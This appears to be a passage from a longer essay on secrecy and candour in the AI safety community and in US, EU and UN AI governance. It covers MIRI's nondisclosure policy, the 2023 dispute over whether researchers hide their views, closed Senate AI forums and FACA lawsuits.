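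Outsiders may not know that a meeting took place. The Summit on Existential Security gathers leaders of the field to discuss threats to humanity's survival. When somebody posted the results of a survey of the 2026 attendees on a public forum, one reader searched for other mentions of that year's summit and found none.

### Why MIRI stopped publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit founded in 2000, has at different times been among the most secretive and the most outspoken groups in the community. In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default". In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about publishing dangerous AI research.

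MIRI was looking for a new theoretical basis for AI that would make systems easier to understand and control than those built with existing methods. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time from this research, and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, doubted that outsiders gained much from the explanations. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations.

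MIRI also hoped that secrecy would stop its researchers from censoring themselves. Staff shied away from ideas they hadn't yet checked for danger, because they knew that an insight into controlling AI might help somebody build a more powerful system years later. When MIRI set up retreats and rooms where everyone agreed to keep the conversation private, researchers reported thinking more freely. British ministers complained of a similar chilling effect, though they feared embarrassment rather than misuse of their ideas.

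Soares gave two examples to show how hard that danger is to predict. Interval arithmetic, a way of keeping track of rounding errors, doesn't make a computer any faster, so publishing a discovery like that is safe. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph, but people relied on it to invent systems that can. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which of the two its own discoveries would resemble.

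MIRI expected the policy to make it harder for it to attract and evaluate new researchers and for donors to judge its work. It also expected less feedback from outside scientists, but still thought it would make faster progress overall.

The policy covered research, but MIRI was fairly open about the strategy behind the policy. It explained that strategy in a long public post, though Soares warned in it that he was trying to convey what he believed but not necessarily why. MIRI's experience is therefore only indirect evidence about what happens when people keep their strategy secret.

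### What came of the policy

In 2018, Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the new research to end soon. A year later, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* announced that the project had "largely failed".

Outsiders had little chance of predicting this. A reviewer comparing AI safety organizations for donors in 2019 pointed out that an organization might publish nothing because its discoveries were dangerous, because it had produced nothing publishable, or because its staff enjoyed thinking they had exciting secrets. The reviewer gave little weight to MIRI's own admission of slow progress, reasoning that organizations differ mostly in how much they boast, but the admission turned out to be more informative than the reviewer thought.

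The failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake. Soares was unsure whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the underlying theory. Outside critics would have helped most if the theory was flawed, since they might have spotted the flaw early, but they would have made little difference if the problem was too hard. MIRI described the approach only in outline, so outsiders can't work out which explanation is right, and a researcher who has a similar idea today can't learn much from the failure.

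It is equally unclear whether the policy prevented any harm, because a project that largely failed may have produced nothing a careless developer could use. MIRI's strongest evidence for the policy is that its researchers felt freer behind closed doors, but that doesn't show they had better ideas.

The effect on fundraising is a little easier to check. MIRI's spending rose from $3.75 million in 2018 to slightly over $7.4 million in 2020, when it felt well enough supported to skip its formal winter fundraiser. Secrecy evidently didn't drive away its main backers, though MIRI might have raised more if it had worked openly. About two-thirds of the support it listed for 2020 came from a single foundation, Open Philanthropy. A foundation giving millions can question the staff at length before it decides, unlike someone giving $500.

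### From secrecy to advocacy

In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, while politicians and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had opened a US Senate forum in 2023 by asking those present how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, and it described candour as a good default.

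In a footnote to the announcement, one colleague dissented, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and companies were more badly needed than philosophical ones aimed at the public. Readers could therefore see that someone inside MIRI objected to the new strategy and why, which is more than OpenAI promises to reveal about a model release. MIRI also published a poll of most of its researchers, whose median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. It is hard to see how an adversary could have used either disclosure.

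MIRI was candid about AI, but that did not make MIRI itself easy to assess. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a reader asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years, with at least a rough description of any projects too dangerous to explain. An employee, speaking personally, replied that MIRI didn't publish exhaustive lists because it wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one, not because it feared speeding up AI. The employee added that donors who wanted a more predictable product should give MIRI less money.

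The reader then asked which projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell. He wrote that other organizations with equally varied projects had to answer such questions. The employee named MIRI's earlier theoretical research and its 2025 book as successes. He said an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". It isn't clear from outside whether this push was part of the project MIRI had already given up on in 2020. The employee admitted that he couldn't offer comparisons to help an outsider judge MIRI's future work.

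So in this case, information was still lacking after the safety argument for withholding it no longer applied. MIRI may be right that a group making long-shot bets shouldn't have to defend each one to the public. But that is an argument for flexibility, and donors should not defer to it as much as they should to a claim that knowledge is dangerous.

### The 2023 dispute over candour

A fiercer dispute concerned opinions that people in the community held privately. Leahy and Alfour (2023), who worked at the AI company Conjecture, wrote in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* that too many people had described the same approach to them. These people thought it would be best to stop progress towards AGI, but considered that infeasible and expected to lose influence if they said what they thought. They therefore promoted something milder and chose their words carefully. Leahy and Alfour called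 this lying because it predictably led others to believe something false.

Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a developer promises to build more powerful models only while its safeguards keep up. They said that many people who endorsed these policies thought privately that progress should already have stopped, and that, as a result, when the two of them called for a halt, they heard that most of the community disagreed. They singled out Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher associated with the policies, for the "loudest silence".

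Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that the risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly, and usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, called the post misleading because it didn't distinguish between different kinds of pause. If companies stopped training larger models while chips and algorithms kept improving, they could make a sudden jump once the pause ended. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, said he would gladly stop all progress towards AGI for 50 years if he had a magic button, but didn't think a generic government pause was good policy.

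| | Would a coordinated slowdown or halt reduce the risk? | What to do in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Leahy and Alfour | Yes | Stop all progress towards AGI |
| Christiano | Yes | Seek clearer evidence of risk before accepting the costs |
| Greenblatt | Yes, if it covered chips as well as training | Mainly safety standards, probably with considerably slower scaling |
| Hubinger | Yes | Avoid a generic government pause |

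All of them thought that slowing down could make people safer, but they disagreed about what to do about it. A politician who heard only that Hubinger supported scaling policies might think he was comfortable with the pace of AI, while one who heard only about the magic button might think he wanted a moratorium. Leahy and Alfour were right that the first impression would be false, but their proposed remedy, a public statement that progress should stop "in a saner world", could create the second.

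Greenblatt's estimates show why the critics' wording mattered. He put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 35%, though he said he hadn't considered the figure carefully, and he thought well-designed scaling policies enforced by a regulator could bring it below 5%. So he agreed that the danger was far above 10%, but not that only a halt could reduce it.

The accusation of lying drew as much criticism as the claim about beliefs. One commenter said he took iron supplements every week but rarely mentioned it, so people wrongly assumed he didn't. By Leahy and Alfour's definition, he argued, he was lying to nearly everyone he met. Eric Neyman, who disclosed that he worked for Christiano, objected that people can't reason together once one side has accused the other of bad faith. Others thought people who kept quiet to protect their influence might sincerely, if mistakenly, believe they were helping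 the world.

Leahy and Alfour's evidence came from private conversations with people they mostly didn't name, so readers couldn't check how common the behaviour was. But they invited anyone who thought progress should stop to say so publicly, and Hubinger partly did so in his reply. Without the public quarrel, outsiders would have known less about what these researchers believed.

### Working in Washington

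Eli Tyre, who had interviewed people in AI policy while evaluating grants, agreed with most of what Leahy and Alfour said but thought the problem was omission. In his experience, advocates would sincerely warn a legislator that AI might help somebody build a biological weapon, but leave out that they also worried about AI taking over.

*Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), a dialogue between Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and a former Conjecture employee posting as OliviaJ, gives reasons why people working on AI safety might play down extinction risk when they talk to officials. OliviaJ, who had moved to Washington, had heard second-hand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they raised the risk. Explaining it also takes a long time, so in a short meeting she was tempted to mention it briefly and spend the rest on weapons and cyberattacks. She worried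 that officials would then hear a request to balance innovation and safety, and wouldn't realise that the speaker thought everyone might die.

Habryka sympathised with people who found the subject hard to explain, but objected to those who hid their connections. He had often heard that members of the community in Washington recruited one another into important positions and asked people not to mention how well they knew each other. OliviaJ said a few people working on AI policy elsewhere had asked her to play down their friendship, so she would look disloyal if she answered honestly.

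Many of these people had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety work. One of its largest donors, Sam Bankman-Fried, had committed an enormous fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. OliviaJ thought some of the resulting stigma was unfair and understood why people wanted to avoid it. Habryka argued that, after FTX, the public had good reason to ask who was connected to whom. He feared that if officials discovered a hidden network on their own, they would suspect everyone in it.

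He considered writing a public account of the network, but said he had promised too many people confidentiality and was afraid of making enemies. OliviaJ had similar fears. If they were right, even people who wanted more openness couldn't easily provide it, because each private conversation added to what they had to keep secret.

The dialogue also complicates the picture of Leahy and Alfour as outsiders demanding honesty. Habryka said that, months before their post, Conjecture had pressed LessWrong to delete comments criticising OpenAI because they would harm Conjecture's private diplomacy with the companies. OliviaJ had heard a somewhat different account from Conjecture. If Habryka's account is right, both sides were tempted to manage what others heard.

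### How wide is the gap between private and public views?

All of this testimony comes from a handful of people, most of whom knew one another. The 2026 summit survey is more systematic. Its results cover 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers. They put the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100 at a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

At least half of these respondents therefore put the risk at 25% or more, well above the 10% in Leahy and Alfour's post. That supports the claim that alarm is widespread among the community's leaders, but not the claim that they hide it, because the published figures don't show what the same people say publicly. The sample may also leave out the people most relevant to that second claim, since those who conceal their views are probably less likely to let an organiser publish them, even anonymously.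 Some readers distrusted the results because the experts were anonymous. Others complained that the invitations favoured one part of the community and that the average hid differences between factions.

A better test would be to ask a large group of researchers and policy staff the same questions, with a random half answering anonymously and the rest under their own names. If the anonymous half gave much higher estimates of the risk, or supported a halt much more often, the difference would directly measure how much people hold back when they are named.

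Reading public statements more closely is a poor substitute. At a Senate hearing in 2023, a senator asked three witnesses about apocalyptic risks from AI and when they might arrive. Jason Matheny, the head of the research institute RAND, said he didn't know. Habryka thought this came close to a lie by Tyre's proposed standard, because he believed Matheny was privately worried. Another commenter, who had watched the same video, first took the answer to be about timing, then agreed after discussion that Matheny had avoided the subject of risk. Matheny may also have meant what he said.

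Some evidence, also anecdotal, suggests that people hold back criticism of the companies. Akash argued in *Akash's Shortform* that many people in AI safety hope to work for a leading developer and expect public criticism to ruin their chances. He thought funding and the community's habit of rewarding "good judgment" also discouraged dissent. A commenter who publicly rated the companies' safety practices agreed that people kept quiet for fear of harming themselves or their organizations. But he had received overwhelmingly positive feedback from senior people on his own ratings, and he thought most criticism of Conjecture's advocacy was deserved. Career concerns seem real, but nobody in the exchange could say how much criticism those concerns had suppressed.

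The argument about candour continued in 2025, when Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* urged people, including those in policy jobs, to say what they believed "loudly and often". He thought that advocates who seem embarrassed by the idea of extinction teach their listeners to find it embarrassing. One sceptic replied that he knew nobody who spoke to elected officials in the timid way Soares described. Neither had measured how officials react. An organization that briefs many legislative offices could do so by varying which concern its staff raise first and recording which offices ask for another meeting.

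### What private talk protects

The best argument for privacy is that it lets people test ideas they haven't finished working out. Someone who suspects that her organization's main project is hopeless needs to discuss that thought with colleagues before staff and donors read it. If her first attempt is public, she may also feel bound to defend it, as the students in Zurich defended their first answers. MIRI's researchers said they had better conversations in private. That is only their own impression, but it fits the evidence from committees.

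Coalitions need some privacy too. Suppose a group worried about extinction and a trade union worried about jobs both want a law requiring tests of new models. Each needs to find out what the other would give up, which neither can do if its members read every tentative offer.

People in this field also have reason to fear hostile quotation. Control AI, a campaign directed by a Conjecture employee against responsible scaling policies, displayed a picture of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with the words "There's a one in four chance AI causes human extinction." Amodei had put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilisation" at between 10% and 25%. The campaign used only the top of his range and changed catastrophe to extinction. One participant in the debate warned that using Amodei's candour against him would teach other executives to say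 less. Another replied that executives have a duty to tell the public what they really believe about a matter this serious, whatever critics do with their statements.

But the risk of hostile quotation is a weaker argument for secrecy than it seems. Amodei's critics misquoted a public statement, so readers could compare the banner with the original and see what had changed. When a private remark leaks, there may be no original to check, and the speaker has to ask people to take her word for what she meant.

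### What private talk hides

In another LessWrong exchange, about whether to discuss how soon AGI might arrive, one participant accepted that some technical details should stay secret but argued that strategy shouldn't. Many of the dangers, they said, come from people acting on bad strategic beliefs, so it would be strange to keep better ones from them. An opponent replied that discussing strategy can reveal technical facts. If somebody expects AGI soon because two methods fit together well, explaining this might prompt a reader to combine them.

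He gave the example of the Space Shuttle. Soviet officials could see that the claimed savings made no sense, so they assumed the Shuttle had a secret purpose and built a copy. He meant this as a warning that a strategy reveals what its makers know. But there was no secret purpose, and the Soviet Union spent a fortune on a wrong guess. The example is at least as good a warning that rivals will imagine secret purposes when they don't believe the public explanation.

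The main difficulty is that outsiders can't tell whether an argument kept private is bad or dangerous. If a researcher says she has strong private reasons to expect AGI within five years, nobody can judge whether those reasons would hold up under questioning. Her friends may not have questioned them either, if they share her assumptions or want to stay on good terms with her. A third participant suggested, as a partial solution, that she publish her forecast, say roughly how much of it rests on reasons she won't share, and give her other reasons in full. Critics could then challenge the public reasons and decide how much to discount the rest.

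Private reasoning also makes it hard to count how many people have thought about a question for themselves. Suppose three respected researchers call a plan sound, and each is right 70% of the time when she works alone. If all three worked independently, a newcomer who began undecided should be about 93% confident in the plan. If two of them are only repeating what the third told them, he should be 70% confident. Knowing only their names, he can't tell which is the case, but he often could if each had published her reasoning.

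Members of the community have described this. One said that people in the San Francisco Bay Area would tell him they believed something because Christiano did, but couldn't say why Christiano believed it. Another had spent years helping to recruit for a secret research programme without knowing the most basic facts about it. He trusted the judgment of a colleague, who trusted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. These are anecdotes, and deferring to an expert is often sensible. But the recruits were making career decisions, and their recruiter couldn't have told them whether the programme was any good.

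That example suggests that privacy becomes hard to defend once someone asks others to act on her argument. While she is still making up her mind, she can reasonably ask a few friends to keep a draft private. But when she asks a donor for money, a graduate for several years of work, or a legislator for a vote, they need to be able to examine the argument they are relying on. If part of it is too dangerous to share, she can at least tell them that she has left something out.

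## What happens when governments take AI advice behind closed doors?

Besides being lobbied about AI, governments ask outsiders for advice by appointing panels or inviting people to meetings. Under a 1972 US law, many such panels are supposed to meet in public by default. Several bodies that have advised the federal government on AI worked in private anyway, either because the law didn't cover them or because officials acted as if it didn't.

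### A presumption of open meetings

The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers groups that the president or a federal agency sets up or uses for advice, if at least one member comes from outside the federal government. Agencies reported 1,021 such committees in 2023. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) quotes a Senate committee's warning that, without public scrutiny, advisers could influence officials in ways that didn't serve the public.

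Suppose an agency asked a dozen outside experts whether the filter on the water-plant model was good enough. *5 U.S.C. Chapter 10 (FACA)* (U.S. Congress, 2022) would require the agency to file a charter stating the panel's purpose and to choose members with a fair balance of views. The agency would have to announce each meeting, normally 15 days ahead, and let the public attend. Anyone could send the panel a written statement. The panel would keep detailed minutes of who came, what they discussed and what they concluded, and let the public inspect its papers. People in the audience would hear who argued what, but the minutes wouldn't have to record it.

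The agency could close the part of the meeting in which the experts discussed requests that get past the filter. It would have to give its reasons in writing and rely on one of ten grounds in a separate law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023), these include protecting trade secrets and national security, but not a wish for franker discussion. Congress evidently worried less about candour than Britain's Burns Commission did.

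The Act still allows a lot of deliberation in private. It doesn't apply to a committee made up entirely of federal employees, a group whose members give advice individually, or a subcommittee that reports to a larger committee. Members may also meet privately to gather information or draft position papers for the public session, and critics suspect that agencies use this exception to do real business by email. Committees that advise the CIA or the Federal Reserve are exempt altogether. Officials can also decide in private what to do with the advice they receive.

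FACA doesn't bind Congress either. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* explains that Congress can choose to apply the Act to a body that advises it. Otherwise, senators may consult whomever they like in private.

### The commission that had to open up

In 2018, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to recommend how the United States should develop AI for defence and security. Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, chaired the 15-member commission. In September 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, asked for access to its meetings and records. *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (Levine, 2020) reports that, by EPIC's count, the commission had held more than a dozen meetings and received over 100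 briefings in the previous six months. The commission acknowledged the request but didn't otherwise reply, and EPIC sued.

EPIC won two rulings against the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In December 2019, federal judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act and had to hand over records on request (EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019)). The government then argued that an agency couldn't also be an advisory committee, so the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) didn't apply. McFadden rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He saw no reason why a commission couldn't both produce existing documents under the Freedom of Information Act and announce and open its future meetings under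 FACA.

The government's fallback argument was that the commissioners were permanent part-time federal employees, which would have exempted them from FACA. But the commission was temporary, and its members all had other jobs and met irregularly. McFadden drew on an earlier ruling that FACA "would be rather easy to avoid" if the government could turn private citizens into employees for a few days. He ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and release its records.

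Seven weeks later, in July 2020, the commission live-streamed its first public meeting. Its members voted unanimously on their recommendations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020). They might have conformed to one another, settled their differences beforehand, or simply agreed. Telling these apart would require knowing how often they had disagreed in private.

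EPIC eventually received thousands of pages of records, including a report on how to run an advisory commission well. EPIC (2020) pointed out that the report made no recommendations about transparency or public participation. EPIC's case page also links one of its records requests to press coverage of Schmidt's role in Rebellion Defense, a start-up that marketed AI systems to the Defense Department. That role is relevant to anyone weighing his commission's advice about military AI.

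It's harder to show that opening the meetings changed the advice. The commission's final report, in spring 2021, urged safeguards on the government's use of AI, but EPIC (2021) complained that it proposed no substantive limits for Congress to enact. EPIC isn't a neutral judge, because it had lobbied for such limits, and the commissioners may have had good reasons to reject them. The commission was meeting by March 2019 and finished its report two years later, but the public couldn't watch until about two-thirds of that time had passed.

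### Nine forums in the Senate

Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums. Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests, from technology companies, venture capital, universities, unions, government agencies and civil society. More than 60 senators attended the first forum, along with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and the heads of Google and Microsoft (Akin Gump, *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum*, 2023).

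Schumer said the purpose was "building a foundation for bipartisan AI policy that Congress can pass" (quoted in Mintz, 2023). He thought ordinary hearings, which revolve around senators' questions, wouldn't work for such a complicated subject. He wanted the guests to talk to one another and look for consensus while senators listened, according to VentureBeat. This is a reasonable defence of the format but not of the secrecy, since the guests could have talked to one another in front of cameras.

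To justify closing the forums to the public, Schumer would have needed to show that people spoke more frankly in private. One guest at the second forum told VentureBeat that the discussion was constructive, bipartisan and in good faith. But technology executives were still speaking in front of the people they have most reason to impress, their competitors and the senators who might regulate them. After the first forum, Schumer reported that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. Keeping a hand down in that room would have been hard, and raising one committed nobody to supporting any particular bill.

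Outsiders did get some information about the forums. Schumer published opening and closing remarks, and *Senator Schumer Closing Statement, Fifth AI Insight Forum* (Schumer, 2023) lists what he took away from that discussion. Many guests also released written statements, and Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* collected information about each session. Like the Bank of England's signed paragraphs, the guests' statements show what they had prepared to say, but not how they responded to disagreement.

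In May 2024, the four senators published a roadmap for AI policy. It called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence, a figure they took from the final report of Schmidt's commission. Critics complained that the roadmap stressed funding over safeguards. But the commission had recommended the same spending after a court made it open its meetings to the public, so the senators' closed meetings probably don't explain the emphasis on funding.

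### Did closed doors sink the legislation?

Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the forums contributed to the failure of AI legislation. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data all died despite support from both parties. They write that, without public hearings, the press and the public understood little about the proposals or the need to act. They had raised a similar objection with Schumer in June 2023, before the forums began. Rotenberg was also EPIC's president when it sued the commission.

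Their explanation fits poorly with the facts of 2023. Senate committees held public hearings on AI, including the one where a senator asked about apocalyptic risks. Axios (2023) reported that the committees, not the forums, were supposed to write the bills. The public also needed little persuading. Hickok and Rotenberg cite a Pew survey from June 2026 in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, but Pew had found the same 52% in August 2023, a month before the first forum. People may well have known little about particular bills, but it is hard to believe that nine televised panels would have taught them much more.

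Party conflict is the obvious rival explanation. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations, which Hickok and Rotenberg acknowledge. He had a motive to blame them, but part of the failure was public. In July 2024, Senator Amy Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass bills on AI in elections by unanimous consent, and a Republican colleague objected. Still, senators did not split entirely along party lines. Communications Daily (2023) noted that Josh Hawley, a Republican who had refused to attend the first forum, co-sponsored an election bill with Klobuchar.

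The states offer a rough comparison. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI, and in each state one party controls the governorship and both houses of the legislature. That fits the party explanation, but it doesn't rule out the other explanation, because those legislatures also hold public hearings.

Openness alone doesn't ensure that a bill becomes law. In 2022, a broad data privacy bill passed a House committee 53 to 2 after public hearings and amendments, but it never reached a vote of the full House. Most bills fail anyway, and the Congress of 2023–24 enacted fewer than 300 laws out of more than 15,000 bills.

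That base rate limits how much anyone can blame on the forums. Suppose a bill had a 5% chance of passing after the closed forums and would have had a 10% chance after open ones. Closure would have halved its chances, but out of 100 such bills, 95 would fail after closed forums and 90 would fail after open ones. Closure would therefore be responsible for only five of the 95 failures, and the chance that any one of those failed bills would have failed anyway is about 95%.

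So I wouldn't put much weight on the claim. The same evidence also weakens Schumer's defense of the forums as a way to reach a bipartisan law, since he didn't get the broad legislation he wanted. If privacy did make anyone franker, it wasn't enough to save the negotiations.

Closed doors more clearly cause another problem, which is that the public can't easily compare what executives tell lawmakers with how their companies lobby. If an executive told 60 senators in private that he welcomed regulation, and his company then lobbied against the bill, the senators might remember, but voters and journalists would have no transcript to check.

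### What Washington was keeping private in late 2026

The government's own testers have also stopped publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. They work at a small Commerce Department centre that tests advanced models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing them. By August, members of Congress were asking why.

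In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader and that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). Two former officials described this arrangement anonymously. Critics feared that the White House might soften the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought closer ties could bring the centre influence and much-needed money. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

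Nobody has shown that the White House altered a finding. But having the centre report to the White House and stop publishing is worse than either change alone. If it still published, outside researchers could repeat its tests and notice if the results became suspiciously reassuring. Officials would at least get an honest answer from an independent centre, even if it published nothing. Without publication or independence, a softened finding could go unnoticed. Information hazards, such as the details of a working cyberattack, are a reason to withhold some results, but not every report on how well a model performs.

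CAISSI's reports are research, but the government has also withheld something closer to a decision, a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. The White House finalized it in August and still hadn't published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month, a watchdog group went to court over what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described a letter in which the administration declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite a September agreement that followed the nonprofit's freedom-of-information lawsuit.

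Keeping a framework secret is harder to justify than hiding exact test questions, because a framework is a general rule, and by Kant's test, officials should be able to defend it in public. Companies can't follow a framework they haven't seen, so presumably the companies it applies to know the rules, but the hospitals and water companies that rely on the models don't.

The president's safety pact with the companies is the reverse case, a public text with private bargaining behind it. At a lunch on 29 September, the heads of the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise to regulate themselves. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) points out that the accord seems to approve of regular meetings between the companies to set safety standards, which antitrust law might otherwise discourage. The morning after the signing, the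 Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, revealed it was investigating several of the signatories. Austin suspects that the administration wants to permit the coordination it likes and threaten the rest.

That is an opinion about motives, and the published text can't settle it. The administration also hasn't said how it will check whether companies keep their promises. FACA probably doesn't apply to the companies' own meetings, because it covers groups that the government sets up or controls to get advice.

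The Act should also apply to the work of the president's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which includes people from outside the government, on a report he has commissioned about AI risks. The council could close sessions on national security, but it would have to explain why. If it submits a public report, the president or his delegate must tell Congress within a year what he will do about each recommendation, or why he will do nothing. Few of the arrangements in this section require officials to respond to the advice they get. But this duty applies only to public reports, so the administration could avoid it by keeping the report private.

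### A lawsuit against a deadline

On 2 November 2026, the watchdog groups CREW, Public Citizen and POGO sued the Pentagon under the Federal Advisory Committee Act over Project Meridian. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had created the project in September to study future warfare and recommend weapons and technologies. *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) alleges that the project had already held at least two meetings without following the Act's rules on openness and balance. Its announced members include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, who both lead major defence contractors. Scott Amey, who works for one of the groups that sued, said the Pentagon was trying to present the project as a "contractor-like service" (Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026)).

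These are the plaintiffs' allegations, and the court may disagree. Even if they win, the ruling could come too late. Hegseth wants final recommendations by 28 January 2027. EPIC waited eight months between suing the AI commission and winning access to its meetings. At that speed, the ruling on Project Meridian would come in July 2027, more than five months after the group is due to finish. A judge can order faster relief, but EPIC asked for that in its records case and didn't get it. An agency that expects a temporary panel to finish before a court rules has little reason to open its meetings.

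### The EU code and the UN panel

The European Union drafted its code of practice for AI companies much more openly than Schumer ran the forums. Nearly 1,000 participants, including academics, civil society groups, companies and independent experts, joined four working groups. The groups' independent chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final code that July. The sessions weren't open to everyone, but anyone could read each draft and see what had changed.

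The companies that build the models had extra access through dedicated workshops with the chairs, on the grounds that they would have to follow the code. That reason has some merit, since a company knows better than anyone whether it can carry out a particular test. But a company can also use the same meeting to argue that a test it dislikes is impractical. The EU's AI Office said it would share minutes of the workshops with the other participants, which would help them answer such arguments, but only after the meeting.

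The drafts show both the value and the limits of publishing text. In the third draft, large-scale illegal discrimination moved from the list of risks that companies had to assess to a list of risks they might consider. Civil society groups could see the change and protest, but they couldn't tell from the draft whether the companies had asked for it or the chairs had decided on their own that discrimination didn't belong with risks such as biological weapons.

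The United Nations set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The General Assembly's resolution requires the panel's 40 members to serve in a personal capacity and disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The panel publishes an annual report, and its co-chairs answer questions from member states, but the resolution doesn't require public meetings. In that respect, the panel resembles SAGE, the British pandemic committee, after the government started naming its members.

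*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, September 2026) reported an investigation into the panel's ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The details of each tie matter, because a researcher whose institute once took a grant from an early investor in an AI company has a weaker interest than someone who owns shares in that company. Open meetings wouldn't have exposed these ties, since an observer could have watched every session without learning who funded the speakers. To find them, journalists needed the members' names and a record of their funding.

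### Who is in the room and who can listen

Secrecy and unequal access are different problems, though critics often object to them together. Before the first Insight Forum, Axios (2023) reported that more than 70 artists who use AI had written to Schumer because companies dominated the conversation. A live broadcast would have let them hear the discussion but not take part in it. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, complained that technology billionaires should lobby "out in public, not behind closed doors" (Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*). Inviting an artist wouldn't have met that objection. She also disliked the rule that senators could only listen, which Schumer could have dropped without opening the forum to the public or changing the guest list.

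Schumer replied that the forums were balanced, but some were less balanced than others. According to Tech Policy Press, only two of the 21 guests at the national security forum came from civil society groups and one came from a union.

| Body | What was closed | Who was inside | What outsiders received | What can be traced to the closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI commission, until July 2020 | Meetings and records | 15 members, with Schmidt as chair | Reports; records and open meetings after two rulings | Outsiders couldn't follow at least 16 months of work; no proven effect on the advice |
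| AI Insight Forums | All nine discussions | 165 guests, and senators | Prepared statements, Schumer's summaries and a roadmap | No full record of what executives told senators; little sign that it sank the bills |
| CAISSI | Test reports, since mid-2026 | Its staff and the White House | No new reports | Nobody outside can check the results |
| White House testing framework | The framework itself | Officials and, presumably, the companies | News that it exists | Nobody else can judge whether the tests are adequate |
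| Project Meridian | At least two meetings, according to the lawsuit | Musk, Luckey and others | The memo that created it | Too early to say |
| EU code of practice | Working groups and company workshops | Nearly 1,000 participants, with extra meetings for companies | Three drafts and the final code | Readers could see changes but not always who wanted them |
| UN scientific panel | Its working discussions | 40 experts | Members' names and reports | Nothing yet; the reported conflicts concern who was inside |

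The distinction matters because fixing one problem can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. Suppose a Senate committee held a televised hearing on the water-plant model and invited only the company's chief executive and two of its competitors. Anyone could watch, but the witnesses would all say that filters work well. If the committee instead met in private and also invited an engineer from the water plant, the senators would learn how long the pumps could run without the control system, but the public would hear none of the testimony.

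## Can a deliberation be partly closed and still accountable?

In *Open versus Closed Deliberation*, a chapter of his book *Secret Government*, Kogelmann (2021) argues that legislators should deliberate behind closed doors, but only if outsiders can hold them to account in a specific way and the right mix of people takes part. An anonymous reader explains both conditions in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023).

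### Two conditions for closing the door

Kogelmann lists four harms that may follow when people can't watch a debate. The losing side can't tell whether anyone considered its views, and members can more easily serve their own interests. Citizens don't hear the reasons that might have made them respect their opponents, and they learn less about the problem.

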